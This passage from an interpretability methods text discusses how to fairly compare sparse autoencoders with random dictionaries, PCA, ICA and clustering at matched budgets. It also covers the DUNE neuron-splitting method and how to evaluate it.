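L0 works best for comparing a trained SAE with a random dictionary. The two can have the same width, selection rule and decoder bias, so at equal L0 they have nearly the same budget. Adaptive PCA is also a reasonable match if researchers report the difference in width. In the GPT-2 example, adaptive PCA was short by only a few coefficients.

Researchers should either give fixed PCA a budget in bits or show its error over a wide range of k so that readers can choose a fair point of comparison. The same applies to ICA, and to clustering when it is compared with an SAE that has more than one active latent per token. Clustering can be compared directly with a TopK SAE at k = 1 if the number of clusters equals the SAE's width, although the SAE has a coefficient that clustering lacks.

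How to match neurons with sparse autoencoder latents depends on the claim. For claims about reconstruction, both methods need to reconstruct the same activation, and a top-k rule needs to select neurons by their contribution to it. For claims about interpretability, the units compared need to fire equally often. For circuits, researchers can compare how many units each method needs to reproduce the same share of the model's behaviour, including error terms for both methods or for neither.

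Some methods have no trade-off between L0 and fidelity. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, split each neuron of a vision model into several subunits that divide its incoming weights between them. A neuron with weights of 2 and 3 might become one subunit with weights (2, 0) and another with (0, 3). The subunits' outputs always add up to the original neuron's, so the reconstruction is exact and a frontier plot can't show whether the split was good. Bağcı and colleagues instead plot how well each method separates concepts against how well it preserves the model's behaviour, and mark how many units it uses per original neuron. They also list PCA as lossless, but that is true only if it keeps every component. With 64 components besides PC1, it lost more than half of GPT-2's variance outside PC1.
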